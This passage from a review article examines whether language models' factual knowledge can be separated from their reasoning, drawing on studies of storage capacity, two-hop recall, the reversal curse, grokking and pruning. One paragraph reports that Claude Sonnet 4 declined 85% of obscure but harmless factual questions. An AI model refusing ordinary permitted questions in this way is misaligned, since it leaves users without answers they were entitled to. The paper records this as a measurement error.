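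They also found that models wasted capacity on facts they could have derived. Learning the difference between two companies' longitudes took about as much capacity as learning an unrelated fact, even when the model was also learning both longitudes. So a model may store things that are not factual knowledge by the definition used here.

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, questioned whether earlier researchers had trained their models well enough to measure capacity. They used random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise every one. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The required width, which is the length of the model's internal vectors, grew only with the logarithm of the number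 of facts:

d = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

For 49,920 facts, this gives a width of about 20, and the attention and MLP layers together had only 4,617 parameters. Counting only those parameters gives far more than 2 bits per parameter because it leaves out the embedding table. Each person, place or thing had its own token, so the table grew in proportion to the number of facts and eventually made up 99% of the model. When all parameters are counted, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, and fits Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that a one-layer transformer can keep its facts in the embeddings.

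When some facts followed from others, Basareh and colleagues could use a narrower model, but only after the full search for good training settings. This may explain why Lu and colleagues saw no saving from derivable facts. All these datasets were small and artificial, and the logarithmic rule may not hold beyond 50,000 facts.

| Experiment | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
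| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | About 2 |
| Same, rounded to 8 bits | Invented biographies | About 2 |
| Same, rounded to 4 bits | Invented biographies | 0.7 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random strings | About 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues, all parameters | Random triples | 2.04 to 2.19 at larger sizes |
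| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

### What a three-billion-parameter model could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, because it is one of roughly 500 plausible years and log₂ 500 is about 9. At 9 bits each, 6 billion bits could hold about 667 million founding years.

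No real model of this size could store that many. The model has to recognise each institution and connect the year to it, which takes more than the 9 bits for the year. Grammar, vocabulary and procedures also use the same parameters. And the rate of 2 bits per parameter is for 1,000 exposures to every fact. At 100 exposures the total falls to about 333 million, and the founding year of a small museum may appear in the training text only a few times.

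At 2 bits per parameter, storing 100 million founding years would take 450 million parameters. That is 15% of a 3-billion-parameter model, but less than 0.05% of a trillion-parameter model. If the largest models could shrink to a few billion parameters by losing only facts, they would have to contain a vast number of facts or store them much less efficiently than the models in these experiments. Nobody has measured how many facts a large commercial model contains or how efficiently it stores them.

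### Factual knowledge in real models

Measurements of real models are less exact, but they show how factual recall changes with size. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with the help of AI agents. Many are about founding years or the research fields of little-known computer scientists, because a model can't work these out by reasoning.

The questions form seven tiers of 200, from well known to obscure. Li set the tiers with six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that no landmark could answer. A later check removed 89 ambiguous questions and left 1,311.

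Li then tested 93 models whose weights are public, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

A = α · log₁₀ N + β

A is the average accuracy across tiers, and N is the number of parameters in billions. The slope α was 0.159, so accuracy was about 16 percentage points higher for a model with ten times as many parameters. The line accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910), which is a close fit for models from 19 developers with different training data.

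Allowing models to reason before answering raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models. The gains were largest on moderately obscure questions, and there were none in the hardest tier. Reasoning can apparently help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a missing one.

In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token (R² = 0.67 against 0.41). This matches what Allen-Zhu and Li found using facts about invented people.

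#### The Densing Law

Li's most important result for the cognitive core concerns time. The "Densing Law" is an observed trend in which the capability that developers get from each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If factual recall followed it, a new model should know far more than an older one of the same size. Li tested this on 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

A = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀ N + β₂ · months

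Doubling every 3.5 months would make β₂ about 0.0129, or 15 percentage points a year. The measured value was 0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so factual recall at a fixed size had barely improved in almost three years. Over a similar period, scores at fixed size on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though just ten models had published scores.

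This is good evidence for the first sense of "separable", in which scores on reasoning and facts change independently. Developers have made models of a given size much better at hard science questions without making them better at recalling obscure facts. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because flat scores on obscure facts could mean either that models have reached their storage limit or that developers have not tried to teach them more of these facts. Some of the gains on GPQA may also come from training on similar questions.

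*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) re-analysed the first version of the work and found serious mistakes. The code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the text, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and dropped the wrong-answer penalty that had caused the scoring problem. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is too wide to be much use.

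The trend over time stayed flat in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made. They add that the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li has found a limit on where the law applies rather than disproved it.

Refusals are another source of error. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its lower score may well be due to these refusals rather than to less factual knowledge.

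#### An assumed division of parameters

To explain the flat trend, Li divides a model's parameters into three groups:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

The groups store facts, procedures and language. In this account, better training has let developers fit the same procedures and language into fewer parameters, while facts still need as many as before. If so, a developer who dropped the facts could keep shrinking the rest.

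Li assumes this division. No experiment in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measures the size of any group or shows that the groups are distinct, and the evidence on superposition suggests that they overlap. The flat trend can't show that different parameters carry facts and reasoning, because it would look the same if every parameter did all three jobs.

### What extra experts improve

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model gives it more storage with almost no extra computation per token. This makes it possible to test whether reasoning depends on storage as much as recall does. If it does, more experts should improve both equally. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that adding experts does not improve the two equally.

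Suppose a model receives a list of connections between points and must decide whether a path of exactly two steps links one given point to another. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer below a certain width cannot do this, however many experts it has. A "dense" transformer, which has one MLP layer in place of the experts, can do it if its width equals the number of points. A dense model's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a model with 64 experts and the same total number of parameters can be only about one-eighth as wide. With enough points and enough experts, the model with experts will therefore fail where the dense model succeeds.

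Memorisation, by contrast, needs a number of parameters that grows in proportion to the number of examples. There are 2ⁿ ways to attach yes-or-no labels to n examples, and a model with W parameters of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) different functions, so it can learn any labelling only if cW is at least n. Not all of these parameters need to be active at once. Jelassi and colleagues showed that a mixture of experts can send each example to the expert that has memorised it, and so use roughly √(nm) active parameters, where m is the width.

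They then trained models on both kinds of task. To test memorisation, they made phone books of up to 3 million entries, each with a five-letter name and an eight-digit number, and recorded the largest book each model could recite with at least 90% accuracy. Mixtures of experts matched dense models with the same total number of parameters. One with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

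The reasoning task was to find the shortest path through new graphs with 50 points. Adding experts improved results only slightly, while widening a dense model consistently helped.

The same pattern appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on trivia questions rose with total parameters, but on mathematics and common-sense questions, mixtures of experts did worse than dense models of the same total size. The mixtures also did much better on mathematics problems from their training data than on similar new ones, which suggests that they had partly memorised the solutions.

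These results support a difference between recall and reasoning, but not the idea that reasoning needs few parameters. Greater width helped on the path problems, and a wider dense model has more parameters and uses more computation. The theorem covers only a single layer that answers immediately, so a deeper model, or one that writes out its steps, might need less width. The trained models were small by current standards and had no reinforcement learning, which has since changed how models reason.

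### The best size for knowledge and for code

Developers with a fixed amount of computation have to choose between a larger model and more training data. The computation for training is roughly

B = 6 · p · t

where p is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, for example, a developer could train a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one of 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

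Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether the best model size for a given compute budget depends on what the model is for. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters with nine compute budgets and tested them on 19 sets of questions, some about knowledge and others about programming, which served as a stand-in for reasoning. For each budget, they compared the best model size for each skill with the size that earlier research had recommended for predicting text in general.

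Larger models trained on less data did best on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more data did best on code. The mix of training text might have caused this, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the proportions at their smallest compute budget. Adding code raised the best model size for code, and adding factual text tended to raise the best size for knowledge. But when the shares were equal, the best size for knowledge was still larger than the best size for code. Roberts and colleagues suggest this is because facts are harder to compress.

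Given this evidence, anyone designing a small reasoning model should probably put more of the budget into data and less into size. The evidence doesn't show how small the model could be, because the best size is the one that gives the lowest error for a particular budget, and a larger budget would make a larger model best for code too. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, because programmers have to remember the names of functions and libraries.

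### Computing more with the same parameters

Whereas mixtures of experts add parameters with little extra computation, looped models apply the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. If reasoning depends mainly on the number of processing steps, looping should improve it without changing how many facts the model can store.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) compared looped models, which run the same layers several times, with ordinary ones on addition and other artificial reasoning problems. A model that ran k layers L times nearly matched one with kL separate layers, and did much better than one that ran the k layers once. Looped models trained on ordinary text predicted it less well than ordinary models of the same effective depth, but their disadvantage was smaller on reasoning questions than on closed-book factual ones.

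*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applied the idea at a larger scale in two models called Ouro, which have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. On many tests they matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. In experiments with invented biographies, models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. Looping therefore made the models better at combining the facts they held without increasing how many they could store.

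This is probably the strongest evidence that some reasoning can improve without extra storage. Each loop still takes about as much computation as another set of layers, so looping could be a good choice for a phone that lacks memory, but less so for one that lacks processing power.

### Whether reasoning needs little space

None of these experiments establishes a minimum size for reasoning, and the measurements of facts don't show that reasoning needs little space. A model could use most of its capacity for facts, for procedures, or for patterns of language that serve both.

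The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many bits a model must learn to reason, for example to prove theorems. Allen-Zhu and Li knew that each invented biography contained 47.6 bits because they had generated the details at random. The written rules for long division fit on a page, but a network that learns division from examples may need far more space than the rules do. A mathematician also uses a great many procedures besides division.

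Lu and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether skills use up a model's capacity. They trained models to memorise company longitudes while also learning either to judge whether one sentence follows from another or to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones. These models memorised fewer longitudes than models that only memorised, and were slightly worse at the skill than models that learned it alone. The two kinds of learning therefore competed for capacity, but these skills are much simpler than mathematical reasoning, and the experiment did not estimate how many parameters they use.

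The success of small models such as HRM-Text and the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model VibeThinker-3B shows only that their sizes are enough for the tests they passed. A smaller model could later do as well. Showing that a size is too small requires a proof like the one in *Mixture of Parrots*, which so far applies only to one-layer models and one kind of graph problem.

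## How reasoning uses what a model has stored

Most questions that require reasoning also require facts, and a model can have the facts stored and still fail to reason with them. Experiments since 2023 show that models recall single facts much more reliably than they compare, reverse or combine them. Models often overcome this difficulty if they write the facts out before answering. Reasoning may therefore depend less on what a model has stored than on what is in its context window, which would matter to anyone who wants a small reasoning model.

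### A question in two steps

Consider the question "In which country was the author of *The Hobbit* born?" The answer is South Africa, and reaching it takes two facts: J. R. R. Tolkien wrote the book, and Tolkien was born in Bloemfontein. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Tolkien is the "bridge entity", which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes a chain of k such facts as

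e(i + 1) = r(i)(e(i)), for i = 0, …, k − 1

Here e(0) is *The Hobbit*, r(0) is "author of", e(1) is Tolkien, r(1) is "country of birth" and e(2) is South Africa.

A model that writes out its steps can recall the facts one at a time. When asked where a book's author was born, it first writes that the author is Tolkien, which requires only one fact. The name is then part of the context, so the model reads it in at the first layer and can use every layer to look up the birthplace.

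A model that must answer immediately has to recall both the book's author and his birthplace before it writes anything. Early layers add "Tolkien" to the vector for the book's title, and later layers must use that result to look up the birthplace. This works only if the birthplace is stored in a layer after the one where the author's name emerges. If the model finds the author in layer 20 but stores the birthplace only in layer 10, it can't use the author's name to look up the birthplace, because layer 10 has already run.

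A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. It may have seen *The Hobbit* and South Africa mentioned together in training. If the author was born in England, it may have just guessed England. To reduce such shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

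### Using a single stored fact

Models can have trouble even when a task involves only one kind of fact. In another part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li again used models trained on five varied biographies of each invented person. These models could give nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of people's university majors. As before, the training questions covered some of the people and the test questions covered others.

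Some questions asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, or which of two people was born in a later month. Others used an arbitrary "luckiness" score the researchers gave to each of 100 majors. The model had to answer immediately in one version, and in the other it first wrote out the relevant attribute, such as "October" or "Music". The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on 50,000 people.

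| Question | Baseline | Immediate answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The 95.3% for even months is less impressive given that the model only had to sort twelve months into two groups, and that it reached just 75.9% with 10,000 people in training. On comparing majors, a larger model scored barely above chance even after 2.5 million training examples. Models trained on a mixture of examples with and without the attributes written out still scored only 55.0% on comparing majors when they had to answer immediately.

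Even simple retrieval depended on the order of the training text. Some models could give a full birth date such as "October 2, 1996" but not the year alone, because they had always seen the year after the month and day. If the biographies always named a person's employer before the employer's city, models did much worse when asked for the city first.

GPT-4 showed a similar weakness. It recalled the birth dates of the celebrities in the test correctly 99% of the time, but when it had to answer immediately which of two was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. It could determine whether two small numbers in the prompt had an even sum without writing out the sum, so its difficulty was in operating on stored facts rather than in the arithmetic.

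Newer models have largely overcome this for well-known facts. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, without writing out any steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7%.

### Facts that work in one direction

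A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, with 30 wordings of each fact. When the descriptions came before the names in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the names came first, the model, given a description, assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

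The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which statements were in GPT-4's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li got the same result under controlled conditions. Their models could almost never give even a person's first name from all of that person's attributes, unless the training biographies had put some attributes before the name.

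GPT-4 easily reverses a statement that is in the prompt, so the failure is not one of logic. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed question must also be valid. The reverse of "A is B's parent" is "B is A's child", and swapping only the names would make the statement false.

Developers can reduce the reversal curse by changing how they train a model. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversals. They argue that training on more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter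 model's score on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing only its training data.

These methods may teach the model the reversed fact separately rather than make the original fact usable in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two training methods that succeed at reversals and found signs that models store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries. If so, a model that can answer both ways needs more capacity to store the same fact. Lu and colleagues saw a similar inefficiency when their models used capacity to store facts they could have derived.

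### Combining facts learned separately

Two-hop questions test whether a model can use one recalled fact to find another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by inventing both facts. They created 693 chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the separate facts. For 450 chains, the training also included the two-hop question, so that the models could learn to connect the facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

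All four models learned the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers tried to fix this in Llama by training the first fact of each chain into the lower layers and the second into the upper ones, so that the model would reach them in the right order. In a separate attempt, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer. Neither helped, so the order of the facts across layers can't be the whole explanation.

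Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on the first fact teaches the model to produce the bridge entity, "Hay", as an output, while training on the second teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal vector that leads to the output may not work as the input. Having the model write the name down solves this, because it then reads the name as ordinary text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence of the same gap with real facts, where models often retrieve the bridge entity but their higher layers don't use it.

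Llama sometimes combined two facts when they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also answered some questions that combined an invented fact with a real one, such as who created the favourite programming language of an invented person. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the combined questions without written steps. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered about 65%, so it could combine facts but did so unreliably.

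The largest models have improved considerably since then. In January 2026, Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine real facts unlikely to appear together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). The models again had to answer without writing any steps.

| Model | Two-hop questions correct (%) | Three-hop questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
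| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from meaningless "filler" text, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to work around it, and there is a small chance that the model was still doing hidden reasoning. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Still, by early 2026 some language models could chain facts without writing out the steps, and the successors to these models probably do better.

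A model's size and training seem to affect its reasoning even when it doesn't need to recall facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites findings that the failures with stored facts don't extend to facts in the prompt. But in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them two facts in the prompt, such as that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. When asked to choose Bob's birth year from three candidates, most models did no better than guessing. The best reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. A model therefore has to learn to reason over given facts without writing out the steps, and it may learn this slowly from ordinary web text.

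### Very long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked whether training alone could teach a model to combine stored facts. They generated a random network of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to others, and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch. The model saw all of these facts, along with many of the two-hop facts that follow from 95% of them, but none of the two-hop facts that follow from the other 5%.

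After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training examples almost perfectly but got at most 9.2% of new two-hop combinations right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Improvement on new examples long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. The model improved only on combinations of facts from the 95%. After two million steps, it still had not learned to combine the remaining 5%, although it had memorised each of those facts.

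Wang and colleagues explain the delay by the number of entries a model has to store. If the training data contains φ two-hop facts for every single fact, a model that memorises everything needs 1 + φ entries per single fact, or ten when φ = 9. A model that works out the two-hop facts needs at most two, one copy of the single fact in its lower layers for the first step and another in its upper layers for the second. Memorising is quicker to learn, but the training method penalises large parameters and so gradually favours the more compact solution. As this account predicts, the model generalised sooner when φ was higher, whereas adding more data at the same φ made little difference.

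The researchers found this two-part circuit by tracing the model's internal vectors. Layers up to the fifth found the bridge entity, and the layers above looked up the second fact. The model failed on the other 5% because those facts had never served as a second step in training, so its upper layers had not stored copies of them. It found the right bridge entity but could not look up the second fact. Sharing parameters between layers improved the results because the upper layers could then use the same stored facts as the lower ones. The looped models described earlier share layers in this way, which may be one reason they combine facts well.

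The result was different for comparison, where the model learned facts such as people's ages and then which of two people was older. After grokking, it could also compare people who had never appeared in a training comparison. The model looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in higher layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Greenblatt also found that large models are better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain of the same length.

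### A search in the parameters or in the prompt

Wang and colleagues then made comparison much harder. Suppose nobody states Ann's or Ben's age, but Ann is younger than Carl, who is 30, and Ben is older than Dora, who is 40. Ann must be younger than Ben. To work out which of them is younger, a model has to find the facts about Carl and Dora among thousands of irrelevant ones, and nothing in the question's wording points to them.

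A small transformer trained on the facts until it grokked scored 99.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the facts in their prompts instead. Both were tested with a selection of about 5,400 facts that was enough to find the answer, and Gemini was also tested with the full set, which averaged about 28,200.

| Model and source of facts | Immediate answer (%) | With written steps (%) |
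|---|---|---|
| Grokked transformer, facts in parameters | 99.3 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, selected facts in prompt | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all facts in prompt | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, selected facts in prompt | 37.3 | 12.0 |

Gemini did worse when it wrote out its steps, mostly because it searched for a while and concluded that the question couldn't be answered. The grokked model had worked out most of the unstated values during training, so it didn't have to search. This is an advantage of storing knowledge in parameters. But the comparison was uneven, because the small model had trained for a long time on this one task and these particular facts, which were new to the large models.

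The large models in this test are now more than two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones. The closest newer evidence is from Greenblatt, who gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of facts in the prompt and asked for chains of lookups without written steps. With the problem and tables repeated, it made no errors on two or three hops and was right more than 75% of the time on four. Those lookups are much easier than Wang and colleagues' task, because each step only requires matching a string in a table. A current model that can run code could probably solve Wang and colleagues' task with a short program, without needing the facts in its parameters. The 99.3% result is therefore good evidence that long training can integrate facts, but weak evidence of what current models can do with facts in a prompt.

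### Information in context is more flexible

The advantage reverses when a model has to use a fact in a way it hasn't practised. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents gave a codebook's full definition, while others used it to encode a message. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definitions but never in the messages.

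The models could recite these definitions from memory, and they could encode messages with the left-out symbols when the definition was in the prompt. But they almost always failed when they had to encode such a message using a definition from memory.

Reversals gave the same result. The models had ample practice with reversal, having seen 19,800 facts in both directions, but they scored close to zero when tested on reversing the 200 facts they had seen in only one. When the researchers put the relevant training document in the prompt, along with irrelevant ones, the models did very well on both tasks.

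The researchers always supplied a document that contained the answer, but a model that is meant to look things up also needs a way to find that document. The models also had to learn how to use retrieved text. When the training data had no documents that showed a fact and its use together, retrieval raised accuracy to only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks.

The two lines of evidence are compatible. Wang and colleagues' model had practised comparisons extensively, which built the right connections into its parameters, whereas Lampinen and colleagues tested uses of knowledge that training had left out. Models seem to use knowledge in their parameters well for the kinds of question they have practised, but to put knowledge in context to new uses more easily. Retrieval helped less in mazes, where agents with access to past episodes got better at reaching objects that had never been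 their target but still often failed.

### Reasoning helps a model recall

Recall also depends on reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions closed-book. Most questions needed only one fact, so there was little to work out.

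The researchers drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Accuracy on a single attempt also rose, which suggests that the gain did not come only from lucky guesses over many attempts. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were few complex questions. Reasoning therefore seemed to help by improving recall rather than by breaking questions into steps.

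Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first was that extra computation helps the model, whatever it writes. To test this, they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the length mattered. But the benefit stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens on one set, and no amount of repetition matched real reasoning across the full range of attempts. Greenblatt's filler numbers probably work the same way.

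The other explanation was that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. Without reasoning, Gemini gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the earlier kings and then named the tenth correctly. To test this more generally, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, and meaningless text of similar length helped much less.

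Recalling facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer when the facts are false. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap arises because models produce more false facts and more wrong answers on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Keeping only answers whose reasoning contained at least one fact and no false ones would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

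None of this gives a model knowledge it lacks, which fits Li's results on the most obscure questions. By the definition used here, much of what helps isn't reasoning, because repeating "Let me think" combines no information and listing kings is recall.

### Separating fast answers from slow ones

This creates a problem for attempts to measure knowledge and reasoning by switching reasoning off. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, borrowed the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking. They asked 15 models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once for an immediate answer and once with written reasoning. They treat fast accuracy as the measure of knowledge, and the difference between slow and fast accuracy as the contribution of reasoning:

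reasoning gain = (share wrong at first × share of these corrected) − (share right at first × share of these spoiled)

The effect of written reasoning on MMLU scores varied widely by subject. It raised scores by an average of 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered them by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science.

Model size mattered mainly for fast answers. From Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 32B, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the reasoning gain rose by only 5.4, from −3.9 to 1.5. When small models reasoned, they often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Llama 1B did this to 52.6% of its correct answers, compared with 7.2% for Llama 70B. The gap was much smaller for wrong answers, of which Llama 1B corrected 29.4% and Llama 70B corrected 38.1%. Larger models also had less room to improve because more of their fast answers were already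 right, so the small rise in the reasoning gain doesn't show that reasoning ability hardly grows with size.

The researchers also compared each layer's internal vectors in the two modes. The vectors stayed similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones, which the researchers interpret as knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. A simpler possible explanation is that both modes start from the same question, but the higher layers prepare different next words, a single letter in one mode and the start of an explanation in the other. The vectors could then diverge even if every layer handled both knowledge and reasoning.

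The split between fast and slow answers usefully describes when written reasoning helps, but it doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning. An immediate answer can involve reasoning that the model doesn't write out, as the two-hop results show. And if Gekhman and colleagues are right, part of the gain from slow answers comes from better recall. Measuring knowledge by the accuracy of fast answers would then miss some of what a model knows and count it as reasoning.

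Most of the models in the dual-system experiment had no special training in reasoning and only followed a prompt to think at length. This may explain why their losses in history and politics seem to contradict *Thinking to Recall*. QwQ 32B, which was specially trained to reason, gained 4.1 points in history and 10.5 in law but lost 1.5 in political science. Reasoning may help recall mainly in models that have learned to use it well.

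### What each depends on

Reasoning depends on having the right facts available, but they don't have to come from the model's parameters. Once a model writes down a stored fact, that fact is in its context and is as easy to use as one from a document. This supports the idea of a cognitive core, since a model that reasons well over text could in principle get the text from elsewhere. It would still need to know enough to recognise which fact it lacked. In the *Hobbit* question, it has to work out that it needs to know the author before it can look up a birthplace.

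Recall depends partly on reasoning. Models give well-known facts immediately, but they reach some obscure ones only after extra computation or by way of related facts. Removing some facts could therefore keep a model from recalling others that it still stores. For example, a model that had lost the first nine kings of Nepal might fail to name the tenth, even with that name still stored.

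## Removing facts from a trained model

The simplest way to test whether a model can lose facts and still reason is to delete some of its parameters and see which abilities decline first. Researchers have mostly deleted parameters to make models cheaper, and factual recall is usually among the first abilities to decline. Newer methods target recall more directly. They can weaken it with little harm to logic, but they also impair arithmetic, and the facts may still be stored in the model.

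### What pruning damages first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four of Meta's early open models, which had 13 to 33 billion parameters. They mainly used SparseGPT, which goes through the layers in turn, sets a chosen share of the weights to zero and adjusts the rest so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. The table gives the highest sparsity at which accuracy, averaged over the four models, stayed within 5% of its original value.

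| Task | Highest sparsity (%) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 30 |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | 40 |
| TriviaQA, with a supporting text | 50 |
| NaturalQuestions, with a supporting text | 60 |
| Questions with a text that contradicts the true answer | 70 |
| Learning a linear rule from examples in the prompt | 60 |
| Learning a decision tree from examples in the prompt | 70 |

When the supporting text contained a made-up answer, the model had to give that answer instead of the true one. It could not recall a made-up answer from memory, so this test is the best evidence that pruning spared the model's ability to use supplied text. To test whether models could still learn a rule, the researchers listed 32 sets of four numbers in the prompt, each labeled according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a new set.

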